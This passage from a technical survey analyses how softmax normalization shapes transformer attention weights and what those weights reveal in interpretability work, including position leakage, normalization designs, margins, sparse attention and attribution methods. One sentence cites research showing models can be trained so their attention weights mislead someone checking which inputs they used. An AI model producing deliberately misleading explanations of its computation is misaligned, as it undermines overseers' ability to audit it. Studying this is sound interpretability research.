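Mudarisov and colleagues also ran all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace* to see how many tokens a head can separate from the rest. For each query, they took the N tokens with the largest weights and added up their vectors, each multiplied by its weight. They measured the distance from this sum to the weighted vectors of the remaining tokens and compared it with the distance expected for N tokens picked at random. The two distances became statistically indistinguishable once N reached about 6% of the text, or about 60 of 1,024 tokens.

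They conclude that a head can pick out only a small part of its context. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. The distances are also measured between token embeddings, whereas a head adds up values, which can be arranged quite differently.

In a second experiment, a selected token counted as distinguishable if its weighted vector lay closer to the sum than the weighted vector of any unselected token did. The share of distinguishable tokens fell as N rose to about 16, then levelled off between 70% and 85%. The figure of roughly 80%, which the paper presents as a hard geometric limit on a single head, comes from these measurements; the paper's theorem gives only bounds that vary with the weights and distances. Mudarisov and colleagues add that three heads would cover 99% of the selected tokens, since 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.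 This assumes that the heads succeed and fail independently, which is unlikely for heads trained together.

Another way to keep weights sharp is to divide all the scores by a temperature T below 1, but the weights then change more in response to small changes in the scores. Mudarisov and colleagues give the maximum rate of change as 1/(4T). That is correct for one weight's response to its own score, but too low for the weights as a whole. The rate reaches 1/(2T) when two keys have a weight of 0.5 each and one score rises while the other falls. With either maximum, sharper weights are less stable, and in GPT-2 the sensitivity rose steeply at temperatures below 0.1.

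### Position

Suppose a head gives every key the same score at every position. Its scores contain no information about position, but the weight on each key is 1/n at the nth token. If the first token has a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0, the head's output is 1/n, and later layers can read the position from it. The signal is strong at the start of a text and fades quickly. The output falls by 0.033 between the 5th and 6th tokens, but by only 0.000004 between the 500th and 501st.

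Rotary encoding makes the score depend on distance, so that sᵢⱼ = f(i − j) if the content is the same everywhere. The denominator at the ith token is then

exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i − 1))

How far into the sequence this reveals the position depends on f. If the score drops by 1 with each token of distance, the sum reaches 1.57 at the fifth token and never goes above 1.59. If f is flat, the sum keeps growing.

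*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* tried to measure this leakage in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, on Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. For each head, the paper first predicted the scores from only the distance between query and key, with a separate free parameter for every distance, and then added their absolute positions. It measured leakage as the extra share of the variance in the scores that the absolute positions explained. This share averaged 1.4% to 1.8% across heads. In Llama it was about 30% for the first five query positions, 3% for the 13th to 25th, and 0.3% beyond the 200th.

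They then removed the causal mask, so every query could attend to all 256 tokens and every softmax denominator had the same number of terms. Leakage fell to 35% of its former level in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the drop to the softmax denominator and the remaining leakage to position information in the residual stream.

This division has a problem, because the measure uses scores, and a head computes its denominator after its scores, so the denominator can't affect them. Removing the mask doesn't change the scores in the first layer, so the drop must come from later layers. The weights of earlier heads vary with position, their outputs carry this variation into the residual stream, and it reaches the queries and keys of later heads. That would still be leakage through normalization, but from an earlier layer. Part of the drop could also arise because the models never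 ran without a mask in training, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

The shares also depend on which pairs are included in the average. In Mistral, the denominator's share is 88% over all sampled pairs but 49% over the first five query positions, where most of the leakage is. It follows from the algebra that weights reveal position under a causal mask, but it is much less certain how much of a trained model's position information arises this way.

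The leakage doesn't seem to come from a few special heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced the leakage by 8%, while disabling 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

### Designs that loosen or drop normalization

All three effects occur because the weights have a fixed total, a constraint that several designs relax. A key-by-key explanation of a weight is complete if the query and that key are enough to calculate the weight. The table shows whether each design meets this test and whether other keys can change the ratio between two weights. Here pⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight.

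| Design | Weight on key j | Do other keys affect it? | Do other keys affect the ratio of two weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ) | Yes | No |
| Extra constant | exp(sⱼ) / (c + Σ exp(sₘ)) | Yes | No |
| Affine scaling | α pⱼ + β | Yes | Yes |
| Sigmoid attention | 1 / (1 + exp(−sⱼ − b)) | No | No |
| ReLU attention | max(sⱼ, 0) / n | Only through their number | No |
| Plain linear attention | qᵢ · kⱼ | No | No |

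The extra constant c in the softmax denominator acts as a built-in sink with a score of log c and no value vector. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Off-by-one attention sets c to 1, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss learns a separate c for each head. In both, each key's weight still depends on the other keys' scores, so the weights remain an incomplete explanation of what the head does.

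However, the constant gives the scores a fixed zero point. With c = 1, "Mary" has a weight of 0.78 among the four keys. Subtracting 10 from every score, which has no effect under ordinary softmax, lowers that weight to 0.0009. A raw score can therefore be interpreted on its own, and the key biases that cancel under ordinary softmax now affect the weights.

A learned constant doesn't always replace the first-token sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4. An explanation must then account for two thresholds, one fixed and one that varies with the query.

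Gated attention keeps softmax and multiplies the head's output by a factor that depends on the current token. This factor can switch the head off without a sink, but the attention weights still only partly explain what the head does. When Fesser and colleagues tried gating in image models, the idle sinks disappeared and broadcasting sinks became more common.

Bae and colleagues' own design, affine scaling, multiplies the softmax weights by a factor α that the model computes from the text, and then adds β = (α̅ − α)/N, where α̅ is a running average of α and N is the number of keys. In their experiments it put less weight on the first token than either softmax or a learned constant, and training was more stable. But it makes the weights less useful for key-by-key explanation, because adding β lets other keys change the ratio between two keys' weights, which doesn't happen under softmax. For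 example, if α is 0.8 and α̅ is 1, "Mary" has 5.07 times the weight of "John" among the four keys, but 3.60 times once "Anna" is added.

Sigmoid attention drops the shared denominator. Each key's weight depends only on its own score and a threshold of −b, as it would in a softmax over that key and a sink with score −b, so the explanation of a weight is complete as long as b doesn't depend on the text. In the web address example, adding "twitter" would leave the weight on "://" unchanged, and "twitter" could lower the output feature only through its own value. ReLU attention, which Ran-Milo used, sets negative scores to zero. The explanation is then nearly complete, but Ran-Milo divides by the number of keys so that the head can compute averages, which makes the weights depend on length and position again.

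Plain linear attention also passes the test, since the weight is just qᵢ · kⱼ. But models of this kind are worse than softmax models at retrieving one particular item from a long text, as Le and colleagues note, and the remedies make the keys interact again. Some models let old contributions fade at a rate that depends on later tokens. Others use the delta rule, which partly overwrites the most similar stored key whenever a new one arrives. Le and colleagues' correction changes the score itself, to

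kⱼ · q − λ kⱼᵀ Σ q

where Σ is the covariance of all the keys so far and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the query. With softmax, other keys affect the weight but leave the score alone. In this design, a new key can change the scores of all the earlier ones, and even the difference between two scores depends on the rest of the text.

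## Heads whose softmax denominator can be treated as constant

Under softmax, each weight depends on every key's score, but often only slightly. If the score of a key with weight aₖ rises by δ, the denominator grows by a factor of 1 + aₖ(exp(δ) − 1), and every other key's weight shrinks by the same factor. For δ = 1, this lowers the other weights by 0.17% if aₖ is 0.001 and by 46% if aₖ is 0.5.

A modest change in one competing key's score noticeably affects a given key's weight only if the competing key already has substantial weight. A key-by-key explanation can therefore nearly account for the weights in two kinds of head. Broad heads spread their weight so thinly that no key has much of it, while concentrated heads give nearly all of it to one key. But many small changes could still add up in a broad head, so we need a further argument to show that its denominator stays roughly constant.

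### Splitting a weight into position and content

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, made that argument for heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. This model adds a vector for each position to the vector for the token there, so a first-layer key is nearly the sum of a position part and a content part. The score then splits in the same way, into tⱼ from position and uⱼ from content. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, and dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by Σₘ exp(tₘ) gives

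aⱼ ≈ pⱼ cⱼ / Σₘ pₘ cₘ,  with pⱼ = exp(tⱼ) / Σₘ exp(tₘ) and cⱼ = exp(uⱼ)

Gibson calls the numbers pⱼ the positional kernel. They are the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were identical. The content factor cⱼ raises or lowers the weight depending on the token at position j.

The split is approximate because the normalization layer divides each key's input by its length, which depends on both the token and the position. Gibson uses the length that the token's vector would have at the query position for the content part, and a typical token length for the position part. Gibson also moves the query position's own vector from the position part to the content part. This makes the position part small for nearby keys, where most first-layer heads put most of their weight, so its rougher approximation causes little error there.

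On 100 random web texts, the total variation distance between the approximate and true attention patterns was typically 0.05. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, so the approximation put about 5% of the weight on the wrong positions.

### Why the denominator settles

The kernel sums to 1, so the new denominator, Z = Σₘ pₘ cₘ, is a weighted average of the content factors. Averages over many items vary little. If the query is fixed and the other tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the variance of Z is

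Var(Z) = Var(c) Σₘ pₘ²

where the sum leaves out the current token, which is fixed. For a kernel spread evenly over 100 tokens, Σ pₘ² is 0.01. If the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then Z has a standard deviation of 0.03. A kernel spread over only four tokens would give 0.15. The denominator is therefore stable when the kernel is wide and the content factors vary little.

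Gibson also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the content factors lie between two limits A and B:

P(|Z − E[Z]| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−2r² / ((B − A)² Σₘ pₘ²))

The paper omits the leading 2, which is needed to bound deviations in both directions. If the kernel covers 100 tokens and the factors are between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance that Z is off by 0.2 or more is below 0.1%.

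Real tokens aren't independent. If every pair of content factors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes Var(c)(Σ pₘ² + ρ(1 − Σ pₘ²)). A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.03 to 0.10, and widening the kernel barely lowers it, because the second term doesn't shrink. But replacing a single token can change Z by at most pₘ(B − A), or 0.01 in the example, whether or not the tokens are independent. A broad head's weights are therefore nearly modular with respect to any one other key, but not with respect to a change in the whole text.

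The content scores also have to be similar, because exponentiating them magnifies their differences. The table shows how many keys it takes to bring the standard deviation of Z down to 5% of its mean, assuming a flat kernel and independent, normally distributed scores.

| Standard deviation of the content scores | Keys needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 |
| 1 | 687 |
| 2 | about 21,000 |
| 3 | about 3.2 million |

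Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove more generally that the output of one attention layer without position encoding approaches a limit as a prompt of L independent tokens gets longer. Their bound on the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to ln(L) / L^(c/σ²), where σ measures how widely the tokens vary and c depends on the head's matrices. The rate is slow because the exponentials can occasionally be enormous even when the tokens are well behaved. For normally distributed tokens, the limit is linear in the query, apart from a constant, so competition between individual keys disappears.

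### Stability in GPT-2 small

Gibson found that positional kernels in the first layer either cover only nearby tokens, are almost flat, or decay slowly with distance. Gibson tested six of the heads with slowly decaying kernels (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), keeping the query constant by putting the word "the" at the query position, and computed the softmax denominator, Z, for each head.

Within a single text, the softmax denominator Z was moderately stable across positions, relative to its average at each position over 1,000 texts. At the middle position, Z also clustered around a common value across 1,000 texts, more tightly in some heads than in others.

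The denominator varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads respond to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and some texts contain many more of these than others. Program code has an unusual share of stop words and produced outliers in heads 6 and 8. A Java program also had an unusual denominator in head 2. Such failures are to be expected when tokens are correlated, because the type of text shifts many content factors in the same direction, and averaging over more of the same text can't correct for that.

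### Finding neurons with one calibration text

If Z is constant, each token contributes to a head's output independently of the others. The six kernels are similar, so Gibson replaced them with one median kernel and added the heads together. Their combined contribution to the input of a neuron in the following feed-forward layer is then approximately

Σⱼ pⱼ C(token j),  with C(token) = Σₕ cₕ(token) vₕ(token) / Zₕ

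where h runs over the six heads and vₕ(token) is what the token would add to the neuron's input if head h gave it all the weight. C also includes a divisor for the normalization before the feed-forward layer, which Gibson treats as fixed for a given query token and position.

Everything in this formula except Zₕ comes from the model's weights. Zₕ depends on what ordinary text is like, so Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words. C can then be calculated for every token in the vocabulary without running the model again.

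Gibson kept neurons for which the 20th-largest token contribution exceeded 5, a threshold chosen to select at least 100 neurons. Most correspond to a recognizable topic, although some respond mainly to odd fragments of words. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "colour" and "London" raise its input, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it by looking for active neurons there.

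On 1,000 random texts, the predicted contributions had a median correlation of 0.9485 with the real ones, and the median unexplained share of variance was 0.1426. A correlation of 0.9485 would leave only about 0.10 unexplained after the best rescaling and shift, so some of the error is probably systematic. For example, for a neuron for religious texts, the formula consistently underestimated the six heads' contributions on the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words. Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the same domain, or grouping texts by their denominators and using a different constant for each group.

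These figures reflect all the approximations at once, so they don't show how much error comes from the constant denominator alone. They also apply only to the query "the", because Gibson substituted it at every position tested.

Gibson's method would be simpler for models that encode position by adding a number to each score, as ALiBi does, because the kernel is then the softmax of those numbers. Rotary encoding is harder to handle because, with the query fixed, a head could prefer one token to another at even positions and reverse that preference at odd ones. A preliminary look at Pythia models didn't rule this out. Gibson also analyzed only the first layer, where a content factor depends on a single token. In later layers, it can also depend on the surrounding text.

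Explaining a broad head key by key also reveals little about individual keys, since each has a small effect. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) describes how a token's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of near-tied competitors. The table of contributions C is the useful unit of explanation, since it shows what kind of text drives a neuron.

### When one key has a large lead

The weight of a concentrated head is predictable for a different reason. If key j leads each of the n − 1 other keys by a score difference of at least D, its weight is lowest when every rival is exactly D behind, so

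aⱼ ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−D)) ≥ 1 − (n − 1) exp(−D)

This is the bound from *Spatial Induction Heads*, applied to a single target key. With n = 1,000 keys and D = 10, the target's weight stays between 0.95 and 1 however the other keys' scores change, as long as they remain at least 10 below the target's. With a million keys, the same guarantee requires a gap only 6.9 larger.

Here the lead explains the weight, and raising the top score further adds almost nothing to it. If the lead rises from 10 to 15, the weight can increase by at most 0.05. If the lead falls to 5, the guaranteed minimum weight drops to 0.13, which is the actual weight when all 999 other scores are exactly 5 below the top score.

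This complicates experiments that remove one feature at a time. Suppose two feature pairs each add 10 to the score of a key that would otherwise tie with 999 others. Removing only one pair leaves the key's attention weight above 0.95, so each pair looks unimportant. Removing both lowers the weight to 0.001. To see what the pairs do, a researcher would have to remove them together or measure their effect on the score difference.

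The margin also determines how much error an explanation of the scores can tolerate. A lemma in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (2026) covers scores known only to within r. In the worst case, the leader's score is r too high and a rival's is r too low, so an estimated lead of D guarantees a true lead of D − 2r. If the features found by an autoencoder give one key a lead of 14, and the unexplained part of each score is never larger than 2, the true lead is at least 10, and the features explain the weight even though they don't fully explain any score.

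Researchers who design transformers by hand use the same idea. Their constructions often assume hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring key. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) bounds the total difference between the hard and softmax weights by 2n exp(−γ), where γ is the gap between the top score and the rest. On a computer, multiplying the query by a large enough factor makes the exponentials for the other keys round to zero, so softmax attention exactly equals hard attention.

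*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) proves that if scores fall by at least γ with each position away from the highest-scoring key, the output differs from that of hard attention by at most 4 exp(−γ) times the largest value, however many keys there are. With γ = 5, the highest-scoring key has a weight of at least 0.98 in a text of any length. A head that always attends to the previous token could have scores that fall this way.

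### Margins in proofs about a small transformer

Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that output the largest of four numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.44, so if the largest number exceeds the other three by at least 4, its weight is at least 0.98, apart from small effects of position. The largest number has this lead in about 80% of the possible sequences. In another 3%, it occurs more than once, which is harmless because the head copies the same number from each occurrence. In the remaining 17%, the closest rival is only 1 to 3 lower, which is too small a gap to guarantee a weight of 0.98.

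Almost all the variation in the table of attention scores lies along one pair of singular vectors, whose singular value is about 620 times the next largest. Removing the effect of position from the scores left the accuracy almost unchanged.

Even so, this simple description was hard to turn into a strong guarantee. In some of their shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues grouped all numbers at least a chosen gap below the largest and assumed that the head copied the most harmful output in the group. Replacing the score table with its main direction and bounding the rest lowered the best guarantee from 70.2% to 67.5%.

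Simplifying each of the matrices behind the scores separately, and assuming that the errors combined in the worst way, gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. This made r in the lemma above too large for any realistic lead, so the guarantee was useless.

Later work continues to use such proofs, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for judging mechanistic explanations in general. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

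### Training for sparse attention

If competition makes heads hard to explain, training models to attend to fewer tokens might help. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They gave every query-key pair a gate gᵢⱼ, either open (1) or closed (0), and continued training with a penalty on open gates. The penalty adjusts automatically during training to keep the model's prediction loss near a target.

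Only 0.22% of the gates stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo, while the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. GPT-2 averaged far less than one open gate per query, so most of its heads had no open gate at the majority of positions.

But the gates don't reduce the number of competing keys, because they act after softmax:

hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A key with a closed gate contributes no value, but its exponentiated score stays in the denominator. In the running example, suppose only the gate for "Mary" is open. Adding "Anna" as a fifth key with a closed gate lowers the weight on "Mary" from 0.81 to 0.25, which shrinks the head's output by more than two thirds.

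The gates also don't guarantee that one key's score will be much higher than the others. Each gate is open with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−qᵢ · kⱼ)). If one gate is 99% likely to be open and the others are each 99% likely to be closed, the first key's dot product is 9.2 higher than the others. Dividing by √64 reduces this to a score difference of only 1.15. With 31 other keys, the key whose gate is likely to be open would have a weight of 0.09.

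Apart from random sampling, whether a gate opens depends on only one query and one key. A key-by-key explanation can therefore fully account for which tokens a head reads, but not for how strongly it reads them, because that still depends on the other keys.

The sparse models were also simpler to analyze. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. Attention to the first token almost vanished from the sixth layer on, which makes sense if a head can turn off by closing its gates.

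An explanation of a sparse model doesn't necessarily apply to the original. On two tasks, the most important heads in GPT-2 and its sparse version overlapped by about 40–50%, but the individual connections overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues regard this as expected, since they wanted the training to reorganize the computation.

### A few close rivals

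To test whether a head's attention is broad enough to treat its softmax denominator as constant, a researcher can fix the query, run many texts, and record L, the log of the denominator. If L has a standard deviation of 0.05 at a given position, treating the denominator as constant causes errors of about 5% in the weights. For a concentrated head, the researcher can instead record the top key's log odds against all other keys combined. If the log odds stay above 3, that key's weight stays above 0.95. Both tests apply only to the kind of text the researcher samples.

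Many heads fail both tests. The heads that copy names in GPT-2 small put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name, which is too much for a broad head and too little for a concentrated one. When two keys have nearly equal scores and the rest score far lower, their two exponentials make up almost all of the denominator. Two terms are too few for their variations to average out, and neither dominates, so each key's weight is about as sensitive to the other key's score as to its own.

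A margin can still separate a group of keys with similar scores from all the others. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) proves that if K keys all score at least D higher than M others, the M others together get at most M exp(−D)/K times the group's weight. If 3 keys score at least 9 higher than 997 others, for example, the group gets at least 96% of the weight. The bound doesn't determine how the three divide that weight, which depends on the score differences between them.

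The same head can also move between regimes. In a head with an attention sink, one score is well above the rest when nothing matches the query or when one token matches very strongly, but the top two scores are close when the matching token's score is about equal to the sink's.

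## What the weights explain about a head's output

The main reason to explain a head by its weights is that the rest of the model receives the head's weighted sum of values, not its scores. Two sets of scores that give the same weights therefore have the same effect on everything that follows.

### A sum over tokens

Let vⱼ now stand for the value of key j after multiplication by W_O, and let y be the head's output at one query position, so that y = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ. To see what the head contributes to some outcome, a researcher picks a direction t in the residual stream, such as the one that favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. The head's effect along t is

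t · y = Σⱼ aⱼ (t · vⱼ)

With the weights held fixed, this sum is linear in the values and exactly equals the head's whole effect along t. Each token contributes one term, positive or negative. Scores can't be added up this way because they affect the output only through softmax.

Attribution graphs, the graphs of feature influences that Kamath and colleagues extended, depend on this linearity. To keep each edge between two features linear, the researchers freeze every attention pattern at the weights it had on the prompt. If feature n is active at key position j and feature m is active at query position i in the next layer, one head's share of the edge between them is

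fₘ gₙ aᵢⱼ (wₘᵀ W_OV wₙ)

The number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. But this makes the edges through feed-forward layers nonlinear, and they may hold only for inputs close to the original prompt.

Frozen weights show what a head moved between tokens but not why it attended to those tokens. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence meaning 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand" (big). The older graphs, which froze the weights, had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but did not show what turned one into the other. Kamath and colleagues found that a few heads carry these edges and that their scores depend partly on "opposite" features on the query side. When the researchers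 suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms of "small". Suppressing them in a graph with frozen weights would not have affected these edges, because query features act only through the scores.

Luger and colleagues' tool HeadVis displays attention patterns next to attributions for the QK and OV circuits. In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break. Its OV circuit copies as an ordinary induction head's does. But "gleam" doesn't occur earlier in the poem, so the head can't be matching a repeated token. The QK attributions show that it matches on the "ee" sound instead.

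### Large weights on small values

A large weight adds little to a head's output if the value vector it multiplies is small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that many of BERT's heads put most of their weight on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions.

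Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted value, aⱼ|vⱼ|, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. By this measure, the separator token contributed little. Its weight and the length of its value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give it more weight where its value was shorter. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Attention sinks in later models also tend to combine large weights with short values.

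BERT also reduces the influence of common words through their value vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer value vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's average weight was almost unrelated to how common it was (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the weighted value vectors matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

Length is still a rough measure, because it ignores direction. A long value vector at a right angle to the direction t adds nothing along t, and two long value vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel. The term aⱼ(t · vⱼ) accounts for both effects, but it requires choosing t first.

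### How one score changes the output

The weights were fixed in everything so far. To find the effect of a score, we can let them vary and use the derivatives of softmax given earlier, aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) for a key's own weight and −aⱼaₖ for the weight of any other key k:

∂(t · y)/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)(t · vⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ aⱼaₖ(t · vₖ)

The first term contains −aⱼ²(t · vⱼ), which is just what the sum over the other keys needs to become a sum over all keys. That sum is aⱼ(t · y), so

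∂(t · y)/∂sⱼ = aⱼ t · (vⱼ − y)

Raising a key's score increases the head's output y along a direction t only if the key's value has a larger component along t than y does. If all the values are equal, y equals that shared value whatever the weights are, so changing the scores has no effect.

Removing a key completely gives a similar formula. The other weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − aⱼ), and t · y falls by

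aⱼ t · (vⱼ − y) / (1 − aⱼ)

In the four-key example, suppose t · vⱼ is 2 for "Mary", −2 for "John" and 0 for the other two words. The head's output along t is then 1.40.

| Token | Weight | t · vⱼ | Contribution with weights fixed | Effect per unit of its score | Drop in t · y if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.81 | 2 | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.55 |
| "John" | 0.11 | −2 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.42 |
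| "store" | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| "drink" | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

"Store" contributes nothing with the weights fixed, but raising its score lowers the output because it takes weight from "Mary". The score of "John" has a larger effect than its contribution, since any weight it gains comes mostly from a key with the opposite effect. The contributions break down the existing output, and the other two columns show what would change it.

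Recent attribution methods use centred values, meaning the difference between a value and an average. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the credit that reaches a query or key is proportional to aⱼ t · (vⱼ − y). *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) first divides a head's credit among tokens by weight times centred value, then traces each token's share back to whatever contributed to its score. On sentences like those with "Mary" and "John", this method ranked the correct name as the most important token 97% of the time in GPT-2 small.

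### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

The formula also helps make sense of an argument that predates most of this work. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers. A single attention layer then averaged the vectors for all the words, and the network classified the text from that average.

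Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a prediction by checking whether the weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights give different predictions. Neither was reliably true. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with a gradient-based measure and 0.30 with the effect of leaving each word out. In one negative review, Jain and Wallace moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same.

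Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On news articles, a network that weighted all words equally had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned weights.

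Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to make predictions similar to the original model's but with different attention weights. They then used these alternative weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word alone. On film reviews, the simple model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on one medical task, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. They concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that weights can provide one explanation without being the only one.

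A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into the vector for every word. If the vectors all point towards the same verdict, they are nearly equal along t, so changing the weights makes almost no difference. Jain and Wallace's results fit this account. When their networks encoded each word separately, the correlation between the attention weights and the gradient-based measure on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

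*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also showed that models can be trained so that their weights could mislead someone checking which words they used. The dispute established that a weight alone doesn't measure how important a token is, but not that weights are useless. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises researchers to be extremely careful with them. Both sides were asking how important input words are to a prediction, not what one head in a transformer does.

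### Keys with the same value

The derivative can be close to zero even when the attended tokens matter a lot. Suppose two keys each have a score of 5 and a third has a score of 0, and t · v is 1 for the first two and 0 for the third. The output along t is 0.997. Removing either of the first two keys lowers the output by only 0.003, because softmax shifts nearly all of its weight to the other, but removing both lowers the output to zero.

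Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this "attention self-repair" in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone wouldn't save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would make both seem innocent. Among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models, they found self-repair in every input, 65 to 1,200 times on average, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

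Their remedy is to raise the softmax temperature only while computing gradients. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example flatten from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003 to 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The third key now has more weight, and the gradient for each of the first two becomes at least five times larger.

Edin and colleagues combined this softmax change with two other changes to the gradients. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the combined method averaged 2.13 on a measure where higher is better, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on all the tasks. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, it did about as well as earlier methods. The softmax change may have contributed little to the improvement. In a related test on input words, leaving it out usually made little difference and sometimes improved the results, while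 leaving out one of the other changes often cut the scores by half or more.

Whether the larger gradient is the right one depends on the question. The ordinary derivative correctly gives the effect of changing one score. If a change earlier in the model would alter both scores together, the joint effect is more relevant. Edin and colleagues assume that such a change would always alter both, and they acknowledge that this assumption is naive.

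### Saturated attention

Gradients also fail when one key has nearly all the weight. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate activation patching, which gives a component the value it had on a different prompt. Activation patching takes a separate run for each component, and a large model can have billions of components on a single prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient of the output.

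Suppose a key's log odds against all the others are 6, so its weight is 0.998, and a patch lowers its score by 10. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0025 at the starting point, which gives a linear estimate of 0.025 for the drop in weight. The weight actually falls to 0.018, a drop about 40 times larger than the estimate.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found such errors in practice. They compared attribution patching with real patching in the model Pythia-12B. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked as unimportant were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially.

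Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses a linear estimate only for the rest of the model:

estimated effect = Σⱼ (aⱼ patched − aⱼ original) × ∂(output)/∂aⱼ

The correction uses the scores to calculate how the weights change, then uses the weights to calculate how the output changes. Both steps are exact or nearly exact. For all the queries and keys together, the correction takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. In the Pythia-12B example, it found most of the components that the uncorrected method had missed.

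The sum also runs over every key, so the estimate includes the weight that all the other keys gain or lose, even though patching one key changes only that key's score. The estimate doesn't solve the problem of keys with the same value, because it still patches one key at a time.

### Relevance propagation through softmax

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides credit for the model's output among the parts that produced it, working back one layer at a time to the input tokens. At an attention head, the credit can go to the values, the attention weights, or both. One version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values. Another, AttnLRP, gives half to the weights and passes that half back through softmax to the scores, and then to the queries and keys.

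*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out tests, which mask one token at a time and measure how the output changes. The tests used BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. On SST, a set of short texts, the average correlation with the leave-one-out results was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

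Most of the gain on the short texts came from the upper half of the model. Skipping softmax in only the last six of the 12 layers gave a correlation of 0.55, while skipping it in only the first six gave 0.29.

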